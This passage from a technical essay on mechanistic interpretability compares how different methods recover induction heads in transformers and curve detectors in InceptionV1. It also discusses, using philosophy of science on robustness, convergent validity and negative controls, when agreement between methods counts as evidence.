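In the fourth row, the extra information comes from three heads that attend to every copy of the current token. Because these heads are in the first layer, every copy supplies the same vector, so each head behaves much as if it attended only to the current position. The exceptions in the last row are more idiosyncratic. For example, the previous-token head often attends elsewhere after a curly quotation mark or the word "a".

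An explanation that rules nothing out would recover 100%, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. Redwood also tested a version that left the previous-token head and the three copy-attending heads alone. It recovered 91%, only five points more than the version in the fourth row, which explains more about what those heads do.

The simple account correctly identified a route that the model uses, since most of the gap closed when the keys could draw only on the previous token through the previous-token head. But it was wrong to treat that route as the whole mechanism. Redwood described the experiment to some of the people behind the 2022 paper and asked them to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right, so they had presumably regarded the simple account as a simplification. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the project, was harsher in later comments on Redwood Research's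 post, writing that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". Shlegeris also admitted to no longer knowing how to interpret the percentages. A score of 35% could mean either that an explanation is mostly right with pieces missing or that it is too incomplete to be useful.

### Searching for the circuit automatically

ACDC, an algorithm developed from causal scrubbing, deletes connections that hardly affect the output. Conmy and colleagues ran it on an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each. A public software library lists this model under Redwood's name, so it was probably the one Redwood had studied.

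The team took 40 sequences of 300 tokens that contained a repeated pair, A B followed later by A B, and looked only at the model's predictions for the second B. The model's graph had 305 edges. Unlike the indirect-object and greater-than tests, this one had no reference circuit, so the team could not calculate an overlap score. Instead, they measured how far each circuit's predictions were from the full model's and counted its edges. For circuits of more than about 20 edges, ACDC did slightly better than the two older methods.

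Their control is worth copying. They scrambled the model's weights so that it could no longer do induction, then used each method to look for a circuit in the scrambled model that reproduced the original model's predictions. No such circuit should exist, so a method that finds one anyway may be assembling a circuit that the network doesn't use. All the methods did much worse than on the trained model, but the older ones still recovered the predictions to some extent, especially with zeros as replacement values.

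ACDC's circuits passed an intervention test, but the test did not check whether they contained the routes that Redwood had found. ACDC's results also depended on the order in which it examined the heads. The method considers only a narrow class of explanations, in which each connection either matters completely or not at all. It can report that the previous-token head feeds the induction heads, but not that only the previous position matters. Even a graph that matched Redwood's perfectly would omit much of what is in the refined accounts.

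### Learned units for attention

Later methods analyse units learned by a second model instead of heads. A 2024 study that trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers found induction features, each active where a particular token should come next because it followed the same text earlier. In GPT-2 small, these features helped explain why the model has several heads that seem to do induction. Two heads in layer 5 specialise, with one responding even to a single-token match and the other needing a longer match. The study confirmed this difference on repeated text with matches of different lengths.

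This recovery meets the functional-role criterion and improves on the earlier description, which puts both heads in one class. It also allows a check on components, because a feature of the layer's output can be traced to the heads that contribute to it. It provides much less evidence about the causal graph, because an autoencoder trained on a head's output describes what the head writes, not what determines where it attends. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of the position-based version in GPT-2 too, and an output feature for "this token comes next by induction" would look the same whichever version produced it.

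Low-rank decompositions, introduced for this purpose in 2025, replace the attention layer itself. One such method trains a substitute with many very small heads, each of which writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. Its developers describe the heads it produced for Pythia and Llama models as cleaner, finer-grained versions of known heads, including induction heads. These match the originals mainly in role, because one original head may correspond to several small ones and a small one may combine work from several originals. A comparison of components therefore needs groups on both sides.

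Attribution graphs had a different gap. The early ones took each head's attention pattern as given. On a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", such a graph could show that information from the first "Sally" led to the answer "Sally", but not why the head attended there, which is the heart of induction. In 2025 Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to explain attention too. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the product of a query and a key, so if each position's vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

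$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m\,b_n\; u_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_n.$$

Here $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, $u_m$ and $v_n$ are their directions, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices. If the standard account holds, a large term should pair a feature for "the current token is Aunt" with one for "the previous token was Aunt". A head that relied on positions would show a different pattern. This is the feature-based method best suited to testing the matching step, and running it on the small models from 2021 would allow a direct comparison with their weights.

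### Starting from training or from parameters

The last group of methods doesn't begin with activations. Susceptibilities come from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the shape of a model's loss affects learning. The idea is to consider not just the trained weights but a cloud of nearby weights that do almost as well, and to ask how a small change in the training data would shift it. For a component $c$, let $\phi_c$ be the loss when only that component's weights vary, and let $\Delta L$ be the change in loss caused by the change in data. Up to a constant, the component's susceptibility is

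$$\chi_c = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_c, \Delta L),$$

where the covariance is over the cloud of weights. Each head gets one such number for each change in the data, say towards legal text or computer code.

In 2025, researchers computed susceptibilities for a two-layer attention-only model with about three million parameters. The main patterns in the results separated the induction heads from heads that handle common short phrases. Earlier work had labelled the heads of this model, so the study recovered a known distinction in the same network. Both methods study individual heads and sort them into similar groups, although they measure very different things. A susceptibility shows what kind of text a head is sensitive to, but it doesn't measure marks, matches or positions.

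In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examined the weights to explain why training produces this structure. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time until it emerged grew with the square of the context length. The weight matrices again had a simple, interpretable structure. However, this was a similar mechanism in a purpose-built network, and the proof depends on the simplified task and architecture.

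Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, chosen so that the network can do without most of them on any one input. In 2025, researchers applied a version of it to a toy transformer trained to do induction and recovered the two-step circuit they expected from the standard account. Because the pieces add up to the network's own weights, one could check exactly which heads they belong to. Given Redwood's results, a harder test would be whether the method also finds the extra routes in a model trained on real text.

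### Which criteria the recoveries meet

The first table covers later methods applied to a network in which an earlier method had already picked out induction heads, or, in ACDC's case, probably had:

| Later method and network | Components | Functional role | Causal graph | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| behavioural scores (Olsson and colleagues), small attention-only models | met, tested | met, tested | met in outline, tested through the weights | ablations only |
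| causal scrubbing (Redwood Research), two-layer model | assumed, since the test took the chosen heads as given | assumed from attention patterns | simple account failed, refined accounts mostly passed | tested, with the same result |
| ACDC (Conmy and colleagues), probably the same model | not compared | met for the final predictions, tested | not compared | met on its own terms |
| attention-output autoencoders, GPT-2 small | features traced to known heads | met, tested, and split into two kinds | assumed | no cross-description test |
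| susceptibilities, model with three million parameters | similar grouping of heads, tested | partly met | not addressed | not addressed |

The second covers findings of a similar head elsewhere, where the old name carries more of the weight:

| Finding | What matches | What the name assumes |
|---|---|---|
| abstract induction heads, 13-billion-parameter model | role on random tokens, tested | the same causal graph |
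| low-rank attention heads, Pythia and Llama | role | that the learned heads reflect how the original ones work |
| attribution graphs that explain attention, Anthropic model | role on single prompts | the same route from an earlier head |
| training analysis (Muşat and colleagues), modified transformer | role and the structure of the weights | that ordinary transformers learn in the same way |
| parameter decomposition, toy transformer | the expected two-step graph, tested | that language models have no important extra steps |

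Functional role is the easiest criterion to meet, and since 2022 it has been part of the definition of an induction head. A study that selects heads by their induction score therefore guarantees a match in role from the start. The recoveries are weakest on the causal graph. Researchers have compared the graph closely with the weights or with interventions only in very small models, and in those models the graph needed substantial revision.

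A cross-description test in GPT-2 small is still missing. A researcher could overwrite either the mark at position 2 or the stored position at position 5, then check whether the autoencoder's induction features change along with the head's attention. The result would show which version of the mechanism those features belong to. It might also differ between the short-match and long-match heads, in which case GPT-2 would have two induction mechanisms.

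### What the heads do and what they are

The best-known challenge to induction heads concerns their importance. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. A rival explanation attributes this learning to function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly encode the task illustrated by a prompt's examples, such as giving a word's opposite. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the two in 12 language models by removing each kind of head. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

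This dispute is about what the mechanism does, and it arises partly from measuring different things. The drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens reflects any helpful use of earlier text, including repeating a name, while few-shot accuracy depends on working out a task. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished these two senses of in-context learning and deliberately chosen the first. Induction heads could matter a great deal for one and little for the other. The new result still counts against the broader hope that explaining induction would also explain few-shot learning in large models.

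An induction head marks, matches and copies in the same way whether or not few-shot learning depends on it. Redwood, by contrast, took the heads' contribution to the loss as given, because that was the quantity to be explained, and showed that the accepted description of their inputs was too simple. This is a disagreement about what the mechanism is, and only such disagreements can show that two methods have found different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

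*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* also reports that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their case was stronger for the moment when induction heads form than for the end of training, because much could change in between without affecting their measure. Researchers who go by location in the network would treat the early and late heads as the same component, whereas those who go by functional role would say that one mechanism had replaced another.

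## Curve detectors from neurons to learned features

Curve detectors are harder to compare one at a time than induction heads are, because they form a family whose members divide up a continuous quantity, orientation. Each responds to curved lines and edges that face a particular way, and together they cover the full circle of orientations. Researchers have described the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a 2014 network that classifies photographs, as neurons, as sparse autoencoder features and, most recently, as a single block of directions. The three descriptions divide the orientations into different numbers of units.

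InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neurons at every position in an image. Its best-known curve detectors are ten neurons in layer mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

### The evidence for ten neurons

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) claimed that these neurons respond to curves rather than to something that accompanies curves, and that they tolerate changes in radius, colour, brightness and texture. They also claimed that the neurons have no important second function and that, as a family, they span all orientations.

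Feature visualisation tested the first claim. The procedure adjusts an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, so whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. The result was always a curve, even when the procedure rewarded variety. This shows what excites the neuron most, but little about its weaker responses.

For those, the team used photographs. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, then compared the labels with the activations of one neuron, 3b:379. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the expected orientation and the weaker ones from flawed curves. Because strong activations are rare, the team also weighted each image by its contribution to the neuron's average activation. Curves and imperfect curves then made up only 55% of the total. The team attributed much of the remainder to labelling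 errors, since a visualisation of what had driven the neuron revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That explanation is a little circular, because the visualisation shows what the neuron's inputs respond to, and many of those inputs are themselves line and curve detectors.

Drawing curves gave the team more control, as they could vary orientation, radius and colour. The best drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Sharp angles produced weaker responses than smooth arcs. The drawings also revealed a weakness, because barely visible changes could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

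To test the claim about the family, Cammarata and colleagues used tuning curves, which plot a unit's activation against one property of the input. As they rotated a photograph of a curve, each neuron's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as it fell, the next neuron's activation rose. But the ten neurons left two large gaps in the circle of orientations and some smaller ones. They noted that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, help fill these gaps.

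### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

None of this shows how the network computes the neurons' activations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer to those in mixed3b. The weights from an early detector to a later one of the same orientation are strongly positive along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron fires when early detectors find pieces of curve in the right places. The next layer uses the mixed3b detectors' outputs to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. The researchers did not understand what many of the smaller weights do.

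In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then used the algorithm they had read from the original circuit to set the weights of a replacement by hand. The replacement had about 50,000 parameters. Its neurons approximated the original neurons' responses to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but it did not handle colours and textures as the original does.

The replacement is a second network, and matching responses establish only weak equivalence between it and InceptionV1. The replacement shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm comes from its own weights. Together, the two results are unusually good evidence for a causal graph in the neuron basis.

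### Detectors for the missing orientations

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and repeated the tests with drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that none of the ten neurons responded to.

These detectors were missing from the list of neurons, but the layer already contained the information, since each new feature is a direction across existing neurons. For example, one double-curve neuron split mainly into two features for single curves facing different ways and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder. It also means that the features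 an autoencoder finds depend on a training setting.

Gorton called this a very early report. It shows some of the new detectors but doesn't count them, and its evidence about curves consists of tuning curves and examples, with no interventions. The main autoencoder for mixed3b covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. In a later autoencoder trained on the whole layer, even the most specialised features had only about 80% of their positive weight on that branch, so the first autoencoder probably missed some features.

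### Ten units against sixteen

Suppose one method reports 10 evenly spaced curve detectors and another reports 16. If both sets start at 0°, the first has a detector every 36° and the second has one every 22.5°. Their orientations coincide only at 0° and 180°, because the largest number that divides both 10 and 16 is 2. If the second set starts at 5° instead, they never coincide. At least eight of the first method's ten detectors therefore have no exact counterpart, however well both methods work.

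The two sets also have different symmetries. Rotating the image by 36° shifts each response in the first set to the next detector, while the second set requires a rotation of 22.5°. A half turn is the only rotation short of a full turn that shifts every response exactly to another detector in both sets.

The two sets can still belong to the same family in an exact sense. Let a detector that prefers orientation $\varphi$ respond to a curve of orientation $\theta$ with activation $f(\theta-\varphi)$, where $f$ is the same bump for every detector. Any such bump is a sum of waves, or harmonics, that repeat once, twice, three times and so on around the circle. If the highest harmonic in $f$ is number $K$, and there are $N \ge 2K+1$ evenly spaced detectors at $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_N$, then

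$$f(\theta-\varphi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos k(\varphi-\varphi_j)\Big]\, f(\theta-\varphi_j).$$

A detector for any orientation is a weighted sum of the detectors in the set. With $K = 4$, nine detectors are enough, so each of the 16 detectors is a weighted sum of the 10, and vice versa. Rotating the image by any angle turns each set's responses into weighted sums of its original responses, so both sets have the same continuous symmetry even though their step sizes differ. With $K = 6$, thirteen detectors are needed, so the set of 16 would capture detail that the set of 10 misses.

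We can therefore test whether two families are the same by checking whether every unit in each is a weighted sum of units in the other. Unlike a threshold on overlap, this relation is transitive, at least when the sums are exact. When all ten neurons barely respond to curves at some orientation, no weighted sum of them with moderate weights can respond strongly to those curves. The ten neurons alone therefore fail the test against Gorton's features. They might pass once the double-curve neurons are added, which pairing units one to one could not have shown.

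### One block for the whole circle

The idea that orientation is continuous inside InceptionV1 is not new. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) already described it as a dimension along which the curve neurons vary. What changed in 2026 was that a method could return the whole circle as one unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, approximate an activation vector $h$ as

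$$h \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g,$$

where $S$ is a small set of active blocks. Each $D_g$ holds several directions instead of one, and $z_g$ gives a position among them. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly a concept is present, while its direction indicates which version of the concept it is.

Their explanation of why an ordinary autoencoder slices up the circle is persuasive. A point on a circle has two coordinates, so describing it exactly takes two active directions. Training favors having few active features, so using one direction that points nearly the right way gives a lower loss. On a flat circle with $N$ evenly spaced directions, the nearest one leaves at most $\sin^2(180^\circ/N)$ of the squared length unexplained. That is 9.5% for 10 directions and 3.8% for 16, so an autoencoder with room for more features can reduce its error by cutting finer slices.

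Fel and colleagues confirmed the tendency on artificial data made by summing points from known shapes. Their blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. The standard autoencoder did not lose the shapes, however, since Goodfire showed in related work that a group of autoencoder features can reconstruct a curved shape that none of them captures alone.

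In InceptionV1, a single block with 16 dimensions was active for curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues moved a drawn curve around the circle and split the variation in the block's contribution into harmonics. They did the same for the layer's raw response to curves:

| Harmonic | Repeats every | Block | Raw response |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 360° | 58.9% | 43.6% |
| second | 180° | 18.3% | 25.9% |
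| third | 120° | 12.0% | 16.8% |
| fourth | 90° | 7.2% | 7.4% |

To check that the higher harmonics were not noise, they gave the same block an artificial input containing only the first harmonic and random noise of matching strength. With this input, each higher harmonic accounted for about 0.04% of the variance.

The harmonics are real but less surprising than the paper makes them seem, because bell-shaped tuning curves produce them automatically. If every detector has a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30°, the first three harmonics carry 64%, 28% and 7% of the variance, whether there are 10 detectors or 16. Although the artificial input rules out noise, the harmonics could still come from a family of ordinary neurons with bell-shaped tuning.

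That makes the harmonics more useful for comparing methods, because their shares of the variance don't depend on how many units a method reports. The table suggests that the block captures most of the family's structure but underrepresents the second and third harmonics. The first four harmonics carry 96% of the block's variance, so $K = 4$ is a fair approximation. Measuring the shares for Gorton's features would show whether those features preserve the structure better.

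Fel and colleagues conclude that the multiplicity of autoencoder features is "an artifact of the featurizer". The evidence supports this conclusion for those features, since the number of slices depends on the dictionary and the penalty. The argument is weaker against the neurons, which are parts of the network with their own weights, whether or not they are the best units in general. The block also reflects a choice, because the team decided in advance to look for groups of 16 directions.

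### Members and family

Most of the evidence linking the three descriptions concerns what the units respond to:

| Criterion | Single units | The family |
|---|---|---|
| components | features are directions across several neurons, with no published one-to-one match | all three descriptions draw on the same network's early layers, but nobody has compared the subspaces they span |
| functional role, inputs | met for some features, not for those in the gaps | features and block both cover orientations that the ten neurons miss |
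| functional role, effects | known in outline for neurons, untested for features | untested for features and for the block |
| causal graph | read from the weights for neurons only | untested across descriptions |
| interventions | no cross-description test | no cross-description test |

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the same kind of tuning curve to identify curve detectors among the features of vision transformers. This shows the same functional role in a different architecture, but not whether those networks build their detectors from smaller curves and lines.

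Fel and colleagues make one claim that goes beyond tuning. Some curve neurons respond at two orientations 180° apart, and the paper describes these neurons as reading from the second harmonic. Their tuning is consistent with this, because adding a second harmonic to the first can produce a small peak opposite the main one. But "reading from" is a causal claim, and the team intervened on an image generator, not on the curve block.

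A cross-description test would start with an image of a curve and rotate the block's contribution by 36° without changing the image. In the idealised case, this means rotating the first harmonic by 36°, the second by 72° and the third by 108°. The neurons in the same layer would necessarily change too, because the block's directions are combinations of those neurons, so the informative measurement is one layer later, in the units that detect circles and spirals. Researchers could compare these units' responses with the responses they give when the curve neurons, or Gorton's features, are set to the values they take on an image that has itself been turned by 36°. The test would be most informative at the orientations in the gaps. If the ten neurons alone failed to reproduce the later responses there while the block and the features succeeded, the original list would have left out part of the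 mechanism.

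## When agreement between methods is evidence

Three kinds of method have found curve detectors in InceptionV1. Whether their agreement is evidence that the detectors are real is a separate question from whether they found the same ones. An apparent mechanism could be an artefact that the method creates and the network lacks. Scientists in many fields treat agreement between different methods as protection against artefacts, and philosophers of science have argued at length about when it provides that protection.

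### The argument from coincidence

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent ways of deriving or measuring it give the same answer. If each of $m$ independent methods goes wrong with probability $p_0$, they all go wrong with probability $p_0^m$. Three such methods that each fail 30% of the time all fail together only 2.7% of the time, whereas an argument that depends on three steps with the same failure rate fails 66% of the time.

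A well-known example comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1983 chapter *Microscopes*. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets show small dots called dense bodies. Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, expected to prove that they were artefacts. Fixing slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with lettered squares let researchers find the same spot with a fluorescence microscope, and the dots were in exactly the same places. The two microscopes rely on unrelated physical processes, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern. The argument establishes only that something is there, and Hacking stresses that nobody needed to know what dense bodies were.

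The other standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms, which rested on thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote that their agreement "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms". The case is strong partly because the methods agreed on a number, which they could have got wrong in many ways. Two methods could easily agree by chance on a yes-or-no question. Agreement on which 26 of 144 heads form a circuit is therefore much better evidence than agreement that a circuit exists.

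### What a second report adds

Suppose a proposed mechanism has a 0.2 probability of being real before anyone tests for it. A method reports it with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, one report raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3}\approx0.43.$$

Two independent reports raise it to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9^2}{0.2\times0.9^2+0.8\times0.3^2}\approx0.69.$$

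Two methods are independent in the relevant sense if, once we know whether the mechanism is real, one method's result tells us nothing more about the other's. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) explains why this matters. Suppose each method finds the mechanism with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. Each positive result is then $0.9/0.3=3$ times as likely if the mechanism is real, and we can multiply the two ratios, to get 9, only if the results are independent in this sense.

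Now suppose that the second method copies the first one's verdict 80% of the time, right or wrong, and otherwise reaches its own. Once the first method has reported the mechanism, the second also does so with probability $0.8+0.2\times0.9=0.98$ if the mechanism is real and $0.8+0.2\times0.3=0.86$ if it is not. Two reports then give

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9\times0.98}{0.2\times0.9\times0.98+0.8\times0.3\times0.86}\approx0.46,$$

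which is hardly more than one report gives. It would take nine partial copies of this kind to add as much as one independent method.

The starting probability matters too. Three independent reports raise a probability of 0.2 to 0.87, but they raise 0.01 only to 0.21. Low starting probabilities are realistic for circuits, because a search may cover thousands of candidates before it returns one. Critics of the broader argument that science's success is evidence of its truth have similarly objected that it ignores base rates.

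### Which differences between methods matter

Stegenga and Menon argue that methods can use different materials, theories or physical processes, which they call ontic independence, without being probabilistically independent. Many philosophers have assumed that ontic independence is enough. Researchers can also wrongly believe that their methods are ontically independent. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw pouches inside bacteria, which they named mesosomes. They used several techniques to preserve the cells and both electron and light microscopes to view them. Others purified mesosomes and tried to work out their function, continuing into the 1970s. Most scientists now think that mesosomes were artefacts of how the samples were prepared.

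Wimsatt describes a case in which the methods shared assumptions instead. Twelve mathematical models by different biologists seemed to show that natural selection between groups is rarely important. But each model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which made group selection look weaker. When the biologist Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles, he found that it could overpower selection between individuals.

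Stegenga and Menon say that shared assumptions are a problem only when they are controversial. Two microscopes can both depend on wave optics, for example, because nobody seriously doubts wave optics.

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) rejects probabilistic independence as the test of whether agreement between methods is evidence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He then tried other pollens, and later powdered minerals. These experiments were nearly identical, so an error in one would probably have affected the rest, but each experiment ruled out a rival explanation. The other pollens showed that the shape of the first grains was not responsible, and the minerals showed that the motion did not need a living source. On Schupbach's account, a new method is useful if the favoured hypothesis would explain why the method found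 the same result, and a rival that has not yet been ruled out would explain why it didn't.

To illustrate with the earlier numbers, suppose that all false reports come from misleading prompts, that 30% of prompt sets are misleading, and that a misleading set produces the same false finding with every method. If two very different methods use the same prompts and agree, the probability that the mechanism is real is 0.40, slightly lower than after one report. The second method is certain to repeat a false finding but might miss a real one, so its agreement counts a little against the mechanism. Agreement from the *same* method on a fresh set of prompts gives 0.69, provided that its misses are independent. Here, new prompts add more support than a new method. *Against methodological gambling* reports that Bayesian models have shown that the general thesis that varied evidence gives better support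 is false or limited in scope.

Schupbach's test is the more useful one for interpretability, because researchers can rarely calculate how independent two methods are but can often name a rival explanation. Its weakness is that researchers can't rule out explanations they haven't thought of. Harris (2025) also argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account has limits when theoretical models agree, but this is less of a concern for interventions on an actual network.

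### When methods disagree

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that methods usually disagree, and that when they do, appeals to robustness are "worse than useless" because having several methods created the problem. Clinicians who watched influenza outbreaks concluded that the virus spreads by contact, while animal experiments and mathematical models suggested that it could travel through the air. Sometimes results can't be compared without extra assumptions, because different experiments describe the world in different terms. Comparing attention heads with learned features raises the same difficulty.

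Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that the point of using several methods is to control for the likely errors of each. On this view, a disagreement is a reason to look for the error, and researchers can often do this in a neural network. For example, if one method detects a component by zeroing its activation, and another resamples the activation and misses the component, researchers can check whether the activation is constant.

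Neither agreement nor disagreement between methods has a definite weight without some estimate of their error rates. For example, if one method reports the mechanism and an independent method with the same error rates does not, the probability that the mechanism is real falls from 0.43 to 0.10. If the second method instead finds only 40% of real mechanisms and reports 10% of false ones, the probability falls only to 0.33.

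### What interpretability methods share

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) applies the argument from multiple determination to explanations of AI systems, which may be artefacts of the method that produced them. Interpretability methods use quite different mathematics but share many possible sources of error.

Two methods being compared often use the same prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of one task can have few edges in common and work poorly on each other's prompts. It also found that a single circuit can combine two mechanisms and still be about as faithful as separate circuits for each. Two methods run on the same mixture of prompts could therefore both return one circuit even though the network has two.

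Methods can also share an ablation baseline. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs that the circuit itself receives. They made small edits to known circuits, including those for indirect object identification and greater-than, to get candidates of equal size. The candidate with the higher faithfulness score sometimes reproduced the model's behaviour less well. Two search algorithms that maximise faithfulness under the same ablation could therefore agree on the worse circuit.

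Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both assume that features are directions and that few are active at once. Ordinary sparse autoencoders therefore tend to split the circle of curve orientations into separate features, as described earlier, so their agreement on this split would not be evidence that the network treats the orientations separately. Attribution methods often share a reliance on gradients. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, so two gradient-based methods may both misjudge a component whose effect is very different when it is fully replaced. Exact patching is a better check on a gradient-based method than another gradient-based method is.

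Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when one was calibrated to reproduce the other's results. Stegenga cites the philosopher William Bechtel's observation that scientists often calibrate new techniques against old ones, which makes later agreement between them unsurprising. Developers of circuit-finding algorithms do this openly. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, counts recovery of published circuits as a sign that the agents' own circuits are genuine, on the grounds that people found the published ones without using its reward. This is a reasonable test of the agents but much weaker evidence for the published circuits, particularly if researchers keep adjusting a method until it finds them. In the extreme case, a method would be published only if it found the indirect-object circuit. The published method would then report that circuit whether or not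 the circuit was right, so its report would leave the probability at 0.43.

The reasoning here risks being circular if researchers use a circuit to validate a method and then use the method to validate the circuit. Testing methods on new tasks is one way to avoid this. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes two tasks chosen because researchers had studied them extensively and two chosen because they had not, and it has a private test set. It also fixes the replacement input for every prompt, since that choice largely defines the task. This makes the ranking of methods fair, but it also means all the methods on the benchmark share their prompts and replacement inputs.

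### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and tabulating all the correlations. Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not correlate too strongly.

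Campbell and Fiske's invented example has three traits, A, B and C. Two measures of A by different methods correlate at 0.57. Measures of A and B correlate at 0.51 when the method is the same, but only at 0.22 when the methods differ. The gap suggests how much of the agreement comes from sharing a method. They ask that the 0.57 be higher than both other correlations.

Real data often failed this test. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst measured with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with itself on a retest. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box. The wheel scores apparently reflected something about how rats behave in wheels.

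We can apply this to circuits by treating each task's circuit as a trait. Li and Subramani's figures are then much like those for the rats. The circuits from two methods for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than the circuits from one method for two different tasks (0.56), so the results fail Campbell and Fiske's comparison.

Mechanistic Validity's *Convergent Validity* adapts the convergent half of the test. It uses Spearman's correlation to compare how weight analysis, activation patching and edge attribution patching rank a model's heads, and Cohen's kappa to compare which heads each method includes in the circuit. It treats a kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement and one below 0.4 as poor, so the earlier example of two 26-head circuits that share 13 heads would narrowly count as poor. The page notes that agreement could reflect a shared bias. Campbell and Fiske would also distinguish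 between the pairs of methods, because they call agreement between very similar methods reliability and agreement between very different ones validity, with a continuum in between. Edge attribution patching approximates activation patching, so agreement between those two is closer to reliability. Agreement between either of them and weight analysis would be stronger evidence.

### Looking where there is nothing to find

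A method that finds a mechanism wherever it is applied provides no evidence that a particular network has one. Negative controls estimate how often a method finds a mechanism that is absent, which is the 0.3 in the probability example. A network with random weights is a natural control because it has learned nothing. Unrestricted alignment maps fail this control, as shown earlier.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with randomised weights. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature and tried to use it to identify where the feature was active. In many settings, scores on this task were similar for trained and random networks, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to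 near chance only when each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so that the input had no consistent structure.

The features could still be real, because a random network passes on information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can find that. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained networks, while in random networks they mostly responded to one or a few. If two methods find a feature for the word "Dallas", their agreement may only reflect the text. A feature that is active for many Texan cities would be better evidence of something learned. The result may also depend on the data, since earlier work on chess found much better features in trained networks than in random ones.

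In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. These constrained autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features tracked known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and how precisely they could edit the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

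The last comparison is the most troubling, because an intervention is supposed to be the stronger test. But one of the baselines was only partly random, since each direction could move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction that began at right angles to a real feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. The results show that the usual scores aren't enough to validate a set of features, but they leave open how much the trained autoencoders had learned.

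### Networks with known answers

Ground-truth controls estimate how often a method finds a mechanism that is there. Hacking's metal grid was such a control for microscopes. People drew the lettered grid large, shrank it photographically and saw the same letters through every kind of microscope, so they knew the microscopes could show a structure of that size correctly.

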